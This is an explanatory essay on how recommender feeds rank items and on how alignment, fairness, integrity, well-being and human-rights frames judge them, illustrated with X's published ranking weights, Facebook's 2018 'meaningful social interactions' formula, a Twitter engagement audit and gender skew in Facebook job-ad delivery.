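# Alignment, fairness, integrity, well-being and human rights as frames for judging recommender systems

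## How a recommender works and the five frames used to judge it

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually without a search query. Social media feeds, news aggregators, music and video services, online shops and advertising networks all use recommender systems. Unlike someone using a search engine, a person who opens a feed hasn't said what they are looking for, so the people who build the feed have to decide beforehand what a good result would be.

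Much of the argument about recommenders is about that decision, and different professions describe it in different terms. AI researchers speak of alignment, computer scientists and discrimination lawyers of fairness, platform staff of integrity, psychologists and public-health officials of well-being, and international lawyers of human rights. Each term names a frame with its own question, unit of analysis, evidence and remedy. It is easier to see how the frames differ once you know what the software does between someone opening an app and the first item appearing.

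### From billions of items to one feed

Most companies don't publish the details of how their recommenders work. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives a good general description. The paper has 21 authors from universities, non-profits and companies including Meta, Google and Spotify, several of whom build large recommenders and drew on that experience. The description is deliberately simple and doesn't match any particular system exactly.

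Real numbers have to come from X, the social network formerly called Twitter. It was the only major network to have published parts of its recommender, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), although the researchers in that article thought the January 2026 release was of little use for understanding how X works. On 13 August 2026, X also published the working weights of its ranking formula (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*) and the code that limits a post's visibility (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). Most of the figures for X below come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walk-through of the code. It deserves some caution, though it agrees with Antipov on the one ratio that both give.

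The process starts with moderation, in which software and human reviewers remove items that break the platform's rules. The system recommends from what remains, though some checks happen later. X's system picks 50 posts for a feed and shows 35, because visibility checks after ranking will remove some. Those checks are stricter for strangers' posts, and 26 of them don't apply when the viewer follows the author. This is because a spam filter tuned to catch nearly all spam also catches innocent posts, and a viewer loses more when the innocent post comes from someone they chose to follow.

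The next step is candidate selection, in which a fast, rough method cuts a pool of possibly billions of items down to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit the viewer. The recommender scores only these candidates. X draws them from recent posts by accounts the viewer follows and from posts by strangers that a model retrieves by matching them to the viewer's past behaviour.

Ranking scores each remaining candidate separately and sorts them by score. Re-ranking then compares the items with one another to add some variety to the feed. On X, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. The system can also lift one little-seen post from an account with fewer than 1,000 followers to around position 15 or 16, to help it find an audience.

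### The score

Ranking is where most of the personalization happens. The usual score for an item $i$ shown to a user $u$ is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_k w_k \, P(\text{reaction } k \mid u,i)+\sum_j v_j \, s_j(u,i)$$

The first sum covers reactions that the model predicts, such as a like, a reply or a long viewing. The company chooses a weight $w_k$ for each probability $P$. Unwelcome reactions carry negative weights. *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, from heise online, lists "not interested" taps, blocks, mutes and reports among the reactions that X predicts. The second sum covers everything else the company wants to count, such as a source's credibility or a quality rating. Each of these signals $s_j$ has its own weight $v_j$.

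In its documentation, X likewise describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement. After Twitter's first code release in March 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* classed the system as a standard engagement-prediction algorithm of the kind most major platforms use. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which came out of a workshop with people from seven large platforms, also says the core is typically a linear combination, but adds that the full version often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments.

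Take two posts and one viewer, who follows both authors. Post A is a travel magazine's photograph of a beach and post B is a columnist's angry political remark. Suppose the model gives A a 0.20 chance of a like, 0.02 of a reply, 0.001 of the viewer copying the link and 0.00001 of a report. For B the chances are 0.06, 0.06, 0.005 and 0.0005. (These probabilities are made up; the weights are the ones X published in August 2026, namely 0.5, 5, 20 and −234.)

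$$A:\; 0.5(0.20)+5(0.02)+20(0.001)-234(0.00001)\approx 0.218$$

$$B:\; 0.5(0.06)+5(0.06)+20(0.005)-234(0.0005)= 0.313$$

B comes first, although the viewer is more than three times as likely to like A. Raising the weight on likes from 0.5 to 2 puts A first, with a score of roughly 0.52 to B's 0.40, even though the predictions about the viewer haven't changed. A also comes first under the original weights if B loses 0.15 because a classifier rates it as low quality, which lowers its score to 0.163. So "the algorithm shows people what they respond to" is an incomplete description, because somebody also decided how much each response should count.

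The weight on reports multiplies the predicted probability that this particular viewer will report the post, and the formula doesn't count reports already made. A claim that circulated, that one report cancels 468 likes, misreads the weights by dividing 234 by 0.5. The number is large because reports are rare. The weights also change, so criticism of a particular formula can go out of date within weeks. According to the commentator Mick's reading of the code in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 by about the start of December.

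The behaviour that the first sum predicts is called engagement, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. In the 2024 journal version of their paper, Stray and colleagues define it as behaviour in the normal course of use that is "thought to correlate with value" to users, the platform or other stakeholders. Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of value itself, and a proxy can be less accurate for some groups than for others. If older people read more slowly, a system that takes reading time as a sign of satisfaction will overestimate their satisfaction.

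Companies know that the proxy is imperfect, which is one reason they include the second sum. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms in its formula. After a month, those users saw about 0.4% more items, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Even a company that cared only about activity would have had reason to keep the quality terms, though a short test would have led it to drop them.

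Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can be said to "maximize engagement". Engagement may be a term in the ranking score, a measure in the one- or two-week experiment used to decide whether a feature launches, a team's goal over six to twelve months, or a target for the whole company. A firm can have different objectives at different levels. Engineers may rank by predicted clicks while executives watch revenue, or prevalence, the share of all content views that fall on rule-breaking content.

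### Five questions about the same feed

Stray and colleagues set out the five frames in a single paragraph of their introduction, and the definitions are short.

Alignment comes from AI research. The aim is to make a system do what its designers and users intend, even though nobody can specify the correct action for every case in advance. A ranking formula is one such incomplete specification. Its weights determine what the system rewards, but they don't account for whether a user who replies to posts all evening later regrets it.

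Fairness concerns how benefits and harms are distributed between people or groups, and its failures are called bias. The frame comes largely from research on discrimination by machine-learning systems. In a recommender, it applies to both users and the suppliers of items. Some users may get worse recommendations because people like them supplied less training data, and suppliers compete for a limited amount of attention.

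The term "integrity" comes from platforms' own content moderation. It covers finding and dealing with content that violates platform policies, whether the problem is obscenity, copyright, crime or misinformation. Content is judged by the company's own rules, so an item can cause harm without being an integrity problem.

The well-being frame comes from the social sciences, public health and government statistics, where the term covers many measures of how people's lives go, both self-reported and objective. Stray and colleagues concede that there is little consensus on a definition.

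The paper covers human rights most briefly, noting only that others have analysed the effects of AI within a human rights framework. This frame comes from international law and is used to judge whether a system infringes recognized rights, such as privacy or freedom of expression, and who has the duty to prevent or remedy that. The paper also mentions a literature on the "ethics" of recommenders but gives it no question of its own, so this section counts five frames.

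An example from Stray and colleagues shows how the frames differ. Suppose a platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder, research indicates that dieting videos make such people worse, and the user has asked for dieting videos. The videos break no rule, so an integrity team would have no grounds to remove them. A psychologist concerned with well-being would hold them back. An alignment researcher would hesitate, because the request may conflict with what the user wants for the coming year. A human-rights lawyer might object that the inference itself intrudes on private health information, and would also weigh the user's freedom to seek information. Someone working on fairness would want to know whether such videos reach some groups, such as teenage girls, more than others. Stray and colleagues ask whether it is reasonable, or even obligatory, to refuse the user's request, and they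 leave the question open.

They also say that there is "substantial overlap" between the frames, since misinformation, polarization or addiction can come up under several of them. Everyday usage makes the frames even harder to separate. When X released its visibility code, it said in a statement Hutchinson quotes that it wanted people to judge "whether the system is fair". The context was whether a platform limits an individual's reach, which is closer to integrity than to the distribution of benefits between groups.

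Stray and colleagues treat all five frames as concerned with values, in the sense of "what a person or group of people consider important in life", without trying to reconcile the frames. This lets them put about thirty values, from privacy to entertainment, in one list, which they compiled from earlier lists and a workshop of some 40 people, almost all based in the United States. Fairness appears in the 2024 version of the list under "legal and human rights", and well-being has its own heading. Alignment is absent, and I think its definition makes this unavoidable, because a system has to be aligned with something and the listed values are the candidates.

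A shared term does not settle which values take priority, however. Free expression and safety are both on the list, and a post that serves one can damage the other. The paper identifies the lack of an agreed process for ranking values, with all the affected parties involved, as a major open problem.

### Whose interests, which evidence, which stage

Those affected parties are the system's stakeholders. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, distinguish six kinds. Consumers receive the recommendations, and providers supply the items. Upstream stakeholders depend on providers, like a songwriter who earns royalties when a singer's recording plays. Downstream stakeholders are affected by the consumer's choice, like children whose teacher picks from a list of recommended books. The other two kinds are the organization that runs the system and third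 parties that have a stake in it without using it, such as an agency that polices discrimination in hiring. Burke and colleagues say that research has looked almost exclusively at consumers. The five frames differ considerably in how many of the six kinds they consider.

| | Alignment | Fairness | Integrity | Well-being | Human rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Does the system do what its designers and users intend or value? | How do benefits and harms fall across people or groups? | Does content or conduct break the platform's rules? | How do people's lives go? | Does the system infringe recognized rights, and who must act? |
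| Whose interests count | Users and the platform | Groups of users and of suppliers | Users who meet rule-breaking content, and the platform | Users, sometimes whole populations | Everyone affected, including non-users |
| Unit of analysis | The objective | The group | The item or account | The life | The right |
| Typical evidence | Comparison of behaviour with what people say they want | Audits of exposure or errors by group | Prevalence and the error rates of moderation | Surveys, health indicators and experiments | Impact assessments, testimony and legal findings |
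| Who usually applies it | AI researchers and ranking teams | Computer scientists and equality regulators | Trust-and-safety staff | Psychologists and public-health bodies | Courts, UN bodies and campaign groups |
| Typical remedy | New objective or weights | Redistribution of attention or accuracy | Removal or demotion | Healthier defaults and limits on use | Prevention, appeals and redress |
| Main pipeline stage | Ranking | Candidate selection and re-ranking | Moderation | After the feed, in people's lives | The whole pipeline and the company behind it |

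The bottom row partly explains why people using different frames talk past each other. Alignment researchers look at the weights, because these are the closest thing to a written statement of the system's purpose. Fairness researchers have reason to look earlier, at candidate selection, which can drop a supplier's items before they are scored. They also have reason to look at re-ranking, because it changes exposure, the attention an item can expect from its position.

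Integrity staff work mainly on moderation, but they also affect ranking through demotion, which means ranking an item lower without removing it. Moderation and ranking are getting harder to separate. In November 2026 X added a label for posts that fish for replies, and it says predicted replies no longer count towards the score of a post with that label. Mick could not confirm from the public code that the final switch was on. If it is, X now changes part of its ranking objective based on a judgment about misconduct.

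Well-being researchers study people weeks or months after the pipeline's last stage, so their findings are the hardest to trace to any particular weight. Most of the studies that Stray and colleagues review cannot separate the effect of ranking from the effects of everything else on social media. Human-rights lawyers have less need to find the responsible stage, because they can hold the company answerable for the whole system, including matters outside the pipeline such as whether people can appeal.

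### Starting from values or from harms

Many critics of recommenders start from harms, and people asked Stray and colleagues why they had not done the same. Reducing a feed's contribution to depression does seem more urgent than keeping users happy. Stray and colleagues answer most fully in the 2022 version of their paper. They grant that the difference between starting from harms and starting from values can be merely verbal, since a harm is often a failure to act on some value. But they think a list of harms alone is too narrow. They point out that the principles of medical ethics include justice, doing good and respect for autonomy, as well as avoiding harm.

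Their stronger argument is that a recommender needs an objective, and a list of bad outcomes does not supply one. A news recommender should not promote falsehoods, but that rule does not determine which true stories to put first. Likewise, if a social media feed should not optimize for engagement, somebody still has to say what it should optimize for.

This seems right as far as engineers are concerned. In the example with two posts, a penalty moved the political remark down, and the beach photograph then ranked first because of its predicted likes, replies and shares. With this kind of harm reduction, engagement still determines the ranking of everything the penalty doesn't apply to.

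It has less force against a regulator. A law can forbid discrimination or require a company to deal with illegal content, and let the company decide the rest of the objective. There is a decent case for this restraint, because people may agree more readily on what is harmful than on what is good, and a government that sets a feed's objective comes close to choosing what its citizens read. The drawback is that the law may act late. In the journal version, Stray and colleagues object that legal duties to assess and reduce risk cover only potential harms and generally lead companies to fix systems they have already built.

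The five frames differ in whether they start from harms or from good outcomes. Integrity starts from violations, and human-rights complaints usually do too, although rights can also require a state or company to take positive steps. Well-being and alignment need some account of what a good outcome is. Fairness can start from either, because the thing to distribute may be a benefit or a harm.

The eight cases that follow all concern recommenders in real use, and each has a public record such as an experiment, an audit, internal documents or a court file. The selection is weighted towards cases where the frames disagree, so it is weak evidence of how often they do.

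## Facebook's 2018 feed change and Twitter's ranking: does engagement show what users want?

Facebook's 2018 ranking change and a 2023 audit of Twitter both concern the weights in a ranking formula. Alignment researchers usually describe such problems in terms of two parties, a principal who wants something done and an agent that does it, which here is software. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) defines recommender alignment as aligning recommendations with the goals of users, system designers and society as a whole. Under this definition there are at least three principals, and their goals often differ.

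### An objective that nobody can finish writing

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a machine's objective with an employment contract. A complete contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, so an agent who pursued the reward would do what the principal wanted. Nobody can write such a contract in practice, because the parties can't foresee everything, extra clauses take time and money, and courts can't verify some of the things that matter. Designers of AI systems face much the same problems, and there are also goals that no known technique can train a system to pursue. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified objectives are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

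They also take a warning from the economics of contracts. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less teaching of creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The school may do better with a flat salary, even though it could easily pay by results. Comments in a feed are like test scores. A company can count billions of them, but giving them a high weight in the ranking draws effort away from whatever it can't count. Much of that effort comes from publishers and politicians, who learn to write posts that the formula will rank highly.

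People cope with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. A worker paid for each box moved across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, while a robot with the same reward will knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think any robust solution to alignment will need a machine equivalent of these implied terms. In one of their examples, Facebook would have to work out how to give its algorithms the whole range of things that users, advertisers and others care about in order to align its feed fully.

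Even a single user can have conflicting preferences. Someone may spend forty minutes reading political quarrels (a revealed preference) but answer "no" when asked whether they want more posts like those (a stated preference). After reviewing a month of their own reading, they might decide that they want the local politics without the quarrels (a considered preference). Stray and colleagues suggest in the 2021 paper that platforms collect considered preferences in roughly this way, by showing users a summary of the past month and giving them time to reflect before they give a rating.

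Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preference. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that this favours impulse. In Lerman's account, fast emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent than reflective ones, so a model trained to predict behaviour learns them best. Lerman calls this misalignment "functional" because the system works as its builders designed it to. The paper draws on earlier research and presents no new data, but the history of Facebook and Twitter gives some evidence on both sides.

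### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

In January 2018 Facebook, now Meta, announced that its News Feed would favour posts that start conversations between friends and relatives. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, wrote that the company would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those higher, which would push down posts from publishers and businesses. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg gave well-being as the reason, citing research that passive viewing was worse for people than interacting with one another. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

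The formula became public in 2021, after former product manager Frances Haugen leaked internal documents. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found from these documents that Facebook also made the 2018 change because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and staff feared that users would eventually leave.

Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that a team built the first version in little over a month. The team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also studied experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, to estimate how much each kind of response encouraged people to post again. The measure therefore combined what users said they valued with what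 would keep them posting.

| Interaction | Points, first half of 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |
| Interaction between members of the same group | total × 0.5 |
| Interaction between strangers | total × 0.3 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. For an RSVP to an event, Hagey and Horwitz give 30 points, while Metz gives 15. The table matches the survey only in part. People had said that whom they interacted with mattered more than how, and the multipliers reflect that. But a reshare with a few words added still earned the top score, even though many people had put a low value on having their posts reshared. Jenna Burrell of the research organization Data & Society noted that the document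 doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts.

The beach photograph and the angry political remark from the earlier example show what these points reward. Their invented chances of a like and a reply stay the same. In this version, friends posted both items, every reply counts as a significant comment, and every copied link counts as a plain reshare. The photograph also has a 0.04 chance of a "love" reaction, and the remark has a 0.05 chance of an "angry" one. Facebook used the points to measure interaction, so applying them to predictions simplifies its system.

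$$\text{Photograph: } 1(0.20)+5(0.04)+5(0.001)+30(0.02)=1.005$$

$$\text{Remark: } 1(0.06)+5(0.05)+5(0.005)+30(0.06)=2.135$$

The remark wins by more than two to one, and comments supply most of its score. Facebook later cut the angry reaction to zero and "love" to two points, and in 2021 it stopped counting predicted comments and shares in favour of political posts. With everything else unchanged, the scores become:

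| Weights | Photograph | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 points | 1.005 | 2.135 |
| Love worth 2, anger worth 0 | 0.885 | 1.885 |
| The same, with no weight on comments or reshares for political posts | 0.885 | 0.060 |

The change to the angry reaction, which got most of the publicity, doesn't alter the order here, though it would matter more for a post that draws many angry taps and little discussion. The multiplier for strangers does alter the order, because at 0.3 it reduces the remark's original score to 0.64. So the formula did hold back quarrels between strangers, provided that being "friends" on Facebook reflected a real relationship. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a 2018 presentation in which a Facebook employee doubted that it did. The employee argued that because a good ranking hides dull acquaintances,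 people have little reason not to add them as "friends", so friendship becomes a poor sign of caring about someone.

### What staff found and what Facebook changed

The change succeeded on the company's own business measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests from August 2018 it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. The evidence that it achieved its announced purpose is much weaker. Cunningham and colleagues cite a Facebook survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group kept off it for six months. In another test, 0.5% more people reported the highest level of satisfaction, but repeated surveys in the summer of 2018 found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. The null result for well-being doesn't prove much, since ranking experiments rarely change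 such broad measures.

Publishers noticed the new incentives within months. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that one of its lists, about things "almost all white people" were guilty of saying, had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. He said posts about self-care and animals had trouble spreading. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported similar complaints from political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had pushed the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

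BuzzFeed and the parties had reasons to blame the algorithm, and they could only estimate its effect. Facebook's data scientists had no such reasons, and they found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. If the parties were right, the company's user experiments would also have missed much of the damage, because the experiments compare people under two rankings, and when a party turns negative, its negative posts can appear in both groups' feeds.

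The most important of several remedies staff proposed concerned "downstream MSI", a term that raised a post's score if Facebook expected people to comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. Facebook removed the term for political and health content in spring 2020, after early tests showed this reduced false content. When the integrity team asked to go further, Zuckerberg was open to testing, but team leader Anna Stepanov wrote in a memo, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Limiting the removal to certain topics mattered most outside the main markets. In an undated experiment plan, Facebook staff proposed extending it to all content in "at-risk" countries, because the classifier for political posts missed many of them there.

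*Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) describes the other main correction. Facebook cut the weight of all emoji reactions from five likes to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. That September it set anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. By then its researchers had known for over a year that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation and anti-vaccine posts. After anger's weight went to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook didn't change, despite fears that it would fall.

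Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the newspaper's headline singled out anger when all five new emojis had the same weight. The correction is fair and makes the episode a better example of incomplete specification, because engineers wanted to give more weight to reactions that convey stronger feelings than a like, but didn't distinguish between those feelings. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to tap "angry" to show they disliked something, although the tap would make Facebook show them more posts like it.

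Facebook's public reply mostly addressed a larger claim about social division. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz. In an internal memo, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, the company argued that polarization in the United States began rising decades before social media and had fallen in some countries with high social media use. It defended the 2018 change by saying it was based on research into well-being, admitted that people were now more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle", and pointed out that hate speech was down to about 0.05% of what people viewed.

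These are good reasons to doubt that Facebook caused national polarization, but they don't address its own staff's narrower finding that the formula rewarded outrage. The hate speech figure doesn't address it either. Harsh attacks on political opponents usually break no rule, so an integrity team could meet its targets while parties kept writing them.

### Asking Twitter users about their own timelines

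Facebook's staff could compare the formula with complaints and general surveys. A more direct test is to ask people about the particular posts an algorithm picked for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this for Twitter in February 2023 in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. They recruited 806 US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. Some took part more than once, which gave 1,730 completed surveys.

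A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each participant's engagement-ranked timeline and covered the screen so that the participant didn't see them yet. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. People may see angry tweets only because they follow angry accounts, and the comparison with the chronological list accounts for this.

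The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations of the variation between participants in the chronological list. Tweets hostile to the author's political opponents made up 11.6% of the ranked tweets, compared with about 8.5% of the chronological ones, a difference of 0.24 standard deviations. The ranked tweets also made readers feel angrier (0.27), though slightly happier too (0.12), and think worse of the other political side (−0.17). Among political tweets alone, the anger expressed by tweet authors was 0.75 standard deviations higher in the ranked list. The results were broadly similar when the language model GPT-4 labelled the tweets in place of the readers.

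Participants' satisfaction, measured by asking whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, was a little higher for the ranked tweets overall (0.06) but lower for the ranked political tweets (−0.18). The audit therefore supports the idea that engagement ranking gives people what they don't want only for political tweets, and even there the gap was only about 0.065 on a scale from −1 for "no" to 1 for "yes".

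The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and participants answered questions about every tweet, which people don't do when they normally read a feed. Engagement may also not have been the only influence on the ranking. Tweets from Elon Musk, who owned the company, appeared 1,387 times in the ranked timelines, compared with 295 for the next most frequent account, the US president's. The news site Platformer had alleged that Twitter added code to boost Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. The chronological baseline also reflects the algorithm's influence, because an algorithm that rewards anger for years affects what people write and whom they follow. That would probably make the audit understate the algorithm's effect.

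### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third timeline. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", kept the top ten and broke ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this timeline had less anger and sadness, more happiness, fewer partisan tweets and less political hostility.

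However, nearly all of the drop in hostility came from people seeing fewer attacks on their own side. They saw about as many attacks on the other side. The timeline was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side, and it made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side. Judged by stated preference, this feed is better, but anyone who wants citizens to meet opposing views has reason to think it worse.

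The finding also complicates Lerman's argument. If hostility were only an impulse that algorithms exploit, asking people to choose ought to reduce it in both directions. Other researchers had found that, on Facebook, stated preferences favoured a reader's own race or religion less than engagement did. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be different, and partly deliberate. But the pool of tweets was very small, and engagement ranking had picked about half of it. Participants might have chosen civil tweets from opponents if more had been available.

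A small adjustment removed most of the difficulty. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the timeline had far fewer hostile tweets and didn't increase exposure to the reader's own side. With only three possible answers and an average rating near 0.5, ties must have been common, so the tie-break had plenty to decide. But the participants didn't ask for it. The researchers added a social goal in the places where users had expressed no preference. (The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a later case, tested whether reranking of this kind changes people's attitudes over months.)

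### What platforms have learned from asking

Platforms can't ask users about every post, and they have a strong commercial reason to use behaviour instead. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham (2023) says the reason is retention, since people return more often to ranked feeds than to chronological ones. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Cunningham and colleagues note that views of content from untrustworthy sources also rose, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. A chronological feed doesn't guarantee better content, because turning off the algorithm also turns off its quality terms.

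Five of the seven platforms at their workshop already asked users about individual posts and trained models to predict everyone else's answers. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook included predicted answers to "is this post worth your time?" in its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. But the predictions are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 with people's real answers, so the model accounts for about 4% of the variation between them. Ranking a feed this way still relies on a proxy for what users want, and that proxy is noisier than clicks. The method is also less common outside the largest companies, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes its use as "far from pervasive".

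Users can also state what they want through settings, but only a few percent change them. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72% did so. When it hid the counts by default and let people bring them back, 35% left them hidden. Neither figure measures how many people want to see like counts, since most seem to accept whatever the company chose. Inferring a preference from time spent in a feed requires the same caution.

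*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) suggests a more modest use for surveys. A platform with too few survey answers to rank by could still use them to check its engagement data. If changes that raise engagement tend to lower satisfaction, the content resembles junk food and the platform should rely on engagement less. If the two rise together, it can keep relying on engagement. By this test, the Twitter audit suggests treating political content separately from other content. Facebook moved in that direction in 2021, and two other platforms at the workshop also used modified rankings for political and health content.

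YouTube saw quicker results from a change similar to the one in Facebook's two-year test of quality terms, described earlier. It lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and passed that of the comparison group. Cunningham and colleagues consider better quality measures and wider use of surveys about individual posts the most promising near-term steps.

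They also report that survey answers depend heavily on the wording, and that a company can try out questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a more controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Facebook may have been right to demote those posts, but by this account it used the survey to show user approval for a decision it had already made.

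### Whose values count

The main objection to the alignment frame is that it leaves open whose values a system should follow, so the same system can be a success by one group's values and a failure by another's. Facebook's 2018 formula was well aligned with executives who wanted more comments. But it had no measurable effect on the well-being it was meant to improve, and it rewarded harsh attacks that Spanish parties said they tried to avoid.

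Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept much of this. Drawing on the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, they argue that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest only on each person's view of their own interests. Somebody has to make a collective judgment about which values to pursue, and the result will be misaligned with some people. They also observe that such a judgment is implicit in a perfect market, which gives little weight to people who start with little. Engagement ranking arguably does the same to people who click and comment little. A small fraction of users usually accounts for most of the clicks and comments, so a company that declines to choose whose values count in effect favours its most active users.

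One reply is to let the affected people choose. In the 2021 paper, Stray and colleagues describe a food-donation charity whose donors, volunteer drivers, recipients and staff helped design the system that matched deliveries. Each person built a model of their own priorities, and the system counted each model's ranking of the options as a vote, with more points for higher places. The researchers who ran the project reported that food was distributed more fairly, and participants also thought the process was fairer. This is evidence that participation can work, but everyone involved could be identified and wanted the food delivered. Facebook had nearly three billion users in 2021, and Spanish parties that compete for the same voters have no such common purpose. A vote would also need rules about who may take part, and a feed affects many people who never open it.

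Another reply is to use people's considered judgments, on the view that they choose better when they have information and time. This helps users who regret an evening of quarrels, but it helps less when the harm falls on someone else. A person could reflect at length and still prefer a feed that attacks only the other party, and the method does not count the interests of the people attacked.

Both replies give users more say than they have now, but both depend on who writes the questions. Before launching its points system, Facebook asked 69,000 people which interactions they found meaningful. It didn't ask what the points would encourage other people to post, which is what political parties later complained about.

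## Job adverts on Facebook: who is shown which opening

The Twitter audit asked people about tweets that had appeared in their timelines. A survey like that can't detect the harm of not being shown something. A woman who never sees an advert for a mechanic's job can't rate it, and she may be satisfied with her feed. Her loss can be detected only by counting how many women and how many men saw the advert, as the fairness frame does.

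Advertisers on Facebook first choose who may see an advert (targeting), and Facebook's software then decides which of those people actually see it (delivery). The first complaints concerned targeting. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica bought housing adverts that excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities", and Facebook later agreed in a lawsuit settlement to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit adverts by age or gender. When the US housing department also blamed the delivery system, Facebook replied that it had "no evidence". *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) recounts this exchange and describes experiments that provided some evidence against the delivery system.

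### How an advert for everyone reaches mostly men

Each time Facebook has room for an advert, it holds an auction among the adverts whose chosen audience includes the person at the screen. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality score}$$

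The action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. The formula is therefore similar to the ranking score for posts, except that it also includes the advertiser's bid. Advertisers usually set only a budget and let Facebook bid for them.

Suppose a garage is hiring and will pay 100 cents for a click. (All the numbers are invented, and the quality score is zero.) The model predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click, so the advert is worth 2 cents for a male viewer and 1 cent for a female viewer. If the best rival advert is worth 1.5 cents for everyone, the garage wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman, although the predicted click rates differ only by a factor of two. Real auctions vary from moment to moment, which makes the skew less extreme, but delivery still leans toward men.

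Prices can skew delivery even when men and women are equally interested. Suppose the predicted click rate is 2% for both, but shops that want female customers raise the best rival bid to 2.5 cents for women, while it is 1.5 cents for men. The garage's advert, worth 2 cents, again reaches only men. If the garage pays 130 cents a click, the advert is worth 2.6 cents and reaches both.

Lambrecht and Tucker found this price effect in a 2019 study of adverts for careers in science and technology. According to *Into the Unknown* (2026), the adverts were meant to be gender-neutral but went disproportionately to men because women were more expensive to reach. *Into the Unknown*, which examines a live campaign offering resources to small-business owners, lists competition as one of three core causes of skew, along with predicted relevance and the different rates at which groups engage with adverts.

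The system uses past clicks to predict who will respond to an advert. If it rarely shows women adverts for mechanics' jobs, it collects little evidence that some of them would click.

Ali and colleagues tested these mechanisms by buying hundreds of adverts for about $8,500, changing one thing at a time while keeping the target audience the same. When they changed only the budget, the audience went from over 55% men at very low budgets to under 45% at high ones. When they changed the content, bodybuilding adverts reached audiences that were over 80% men, and cosmetics adverts reached audiences that were over 90% women.

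One test made images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but the image data remained in the file. Facebook still showed the adverts to different audiences depending on the hidden picture. Viewers couldn't have reacted to a picture they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the image and estimated its appeal itself, probably before anyone had responded to the advert.

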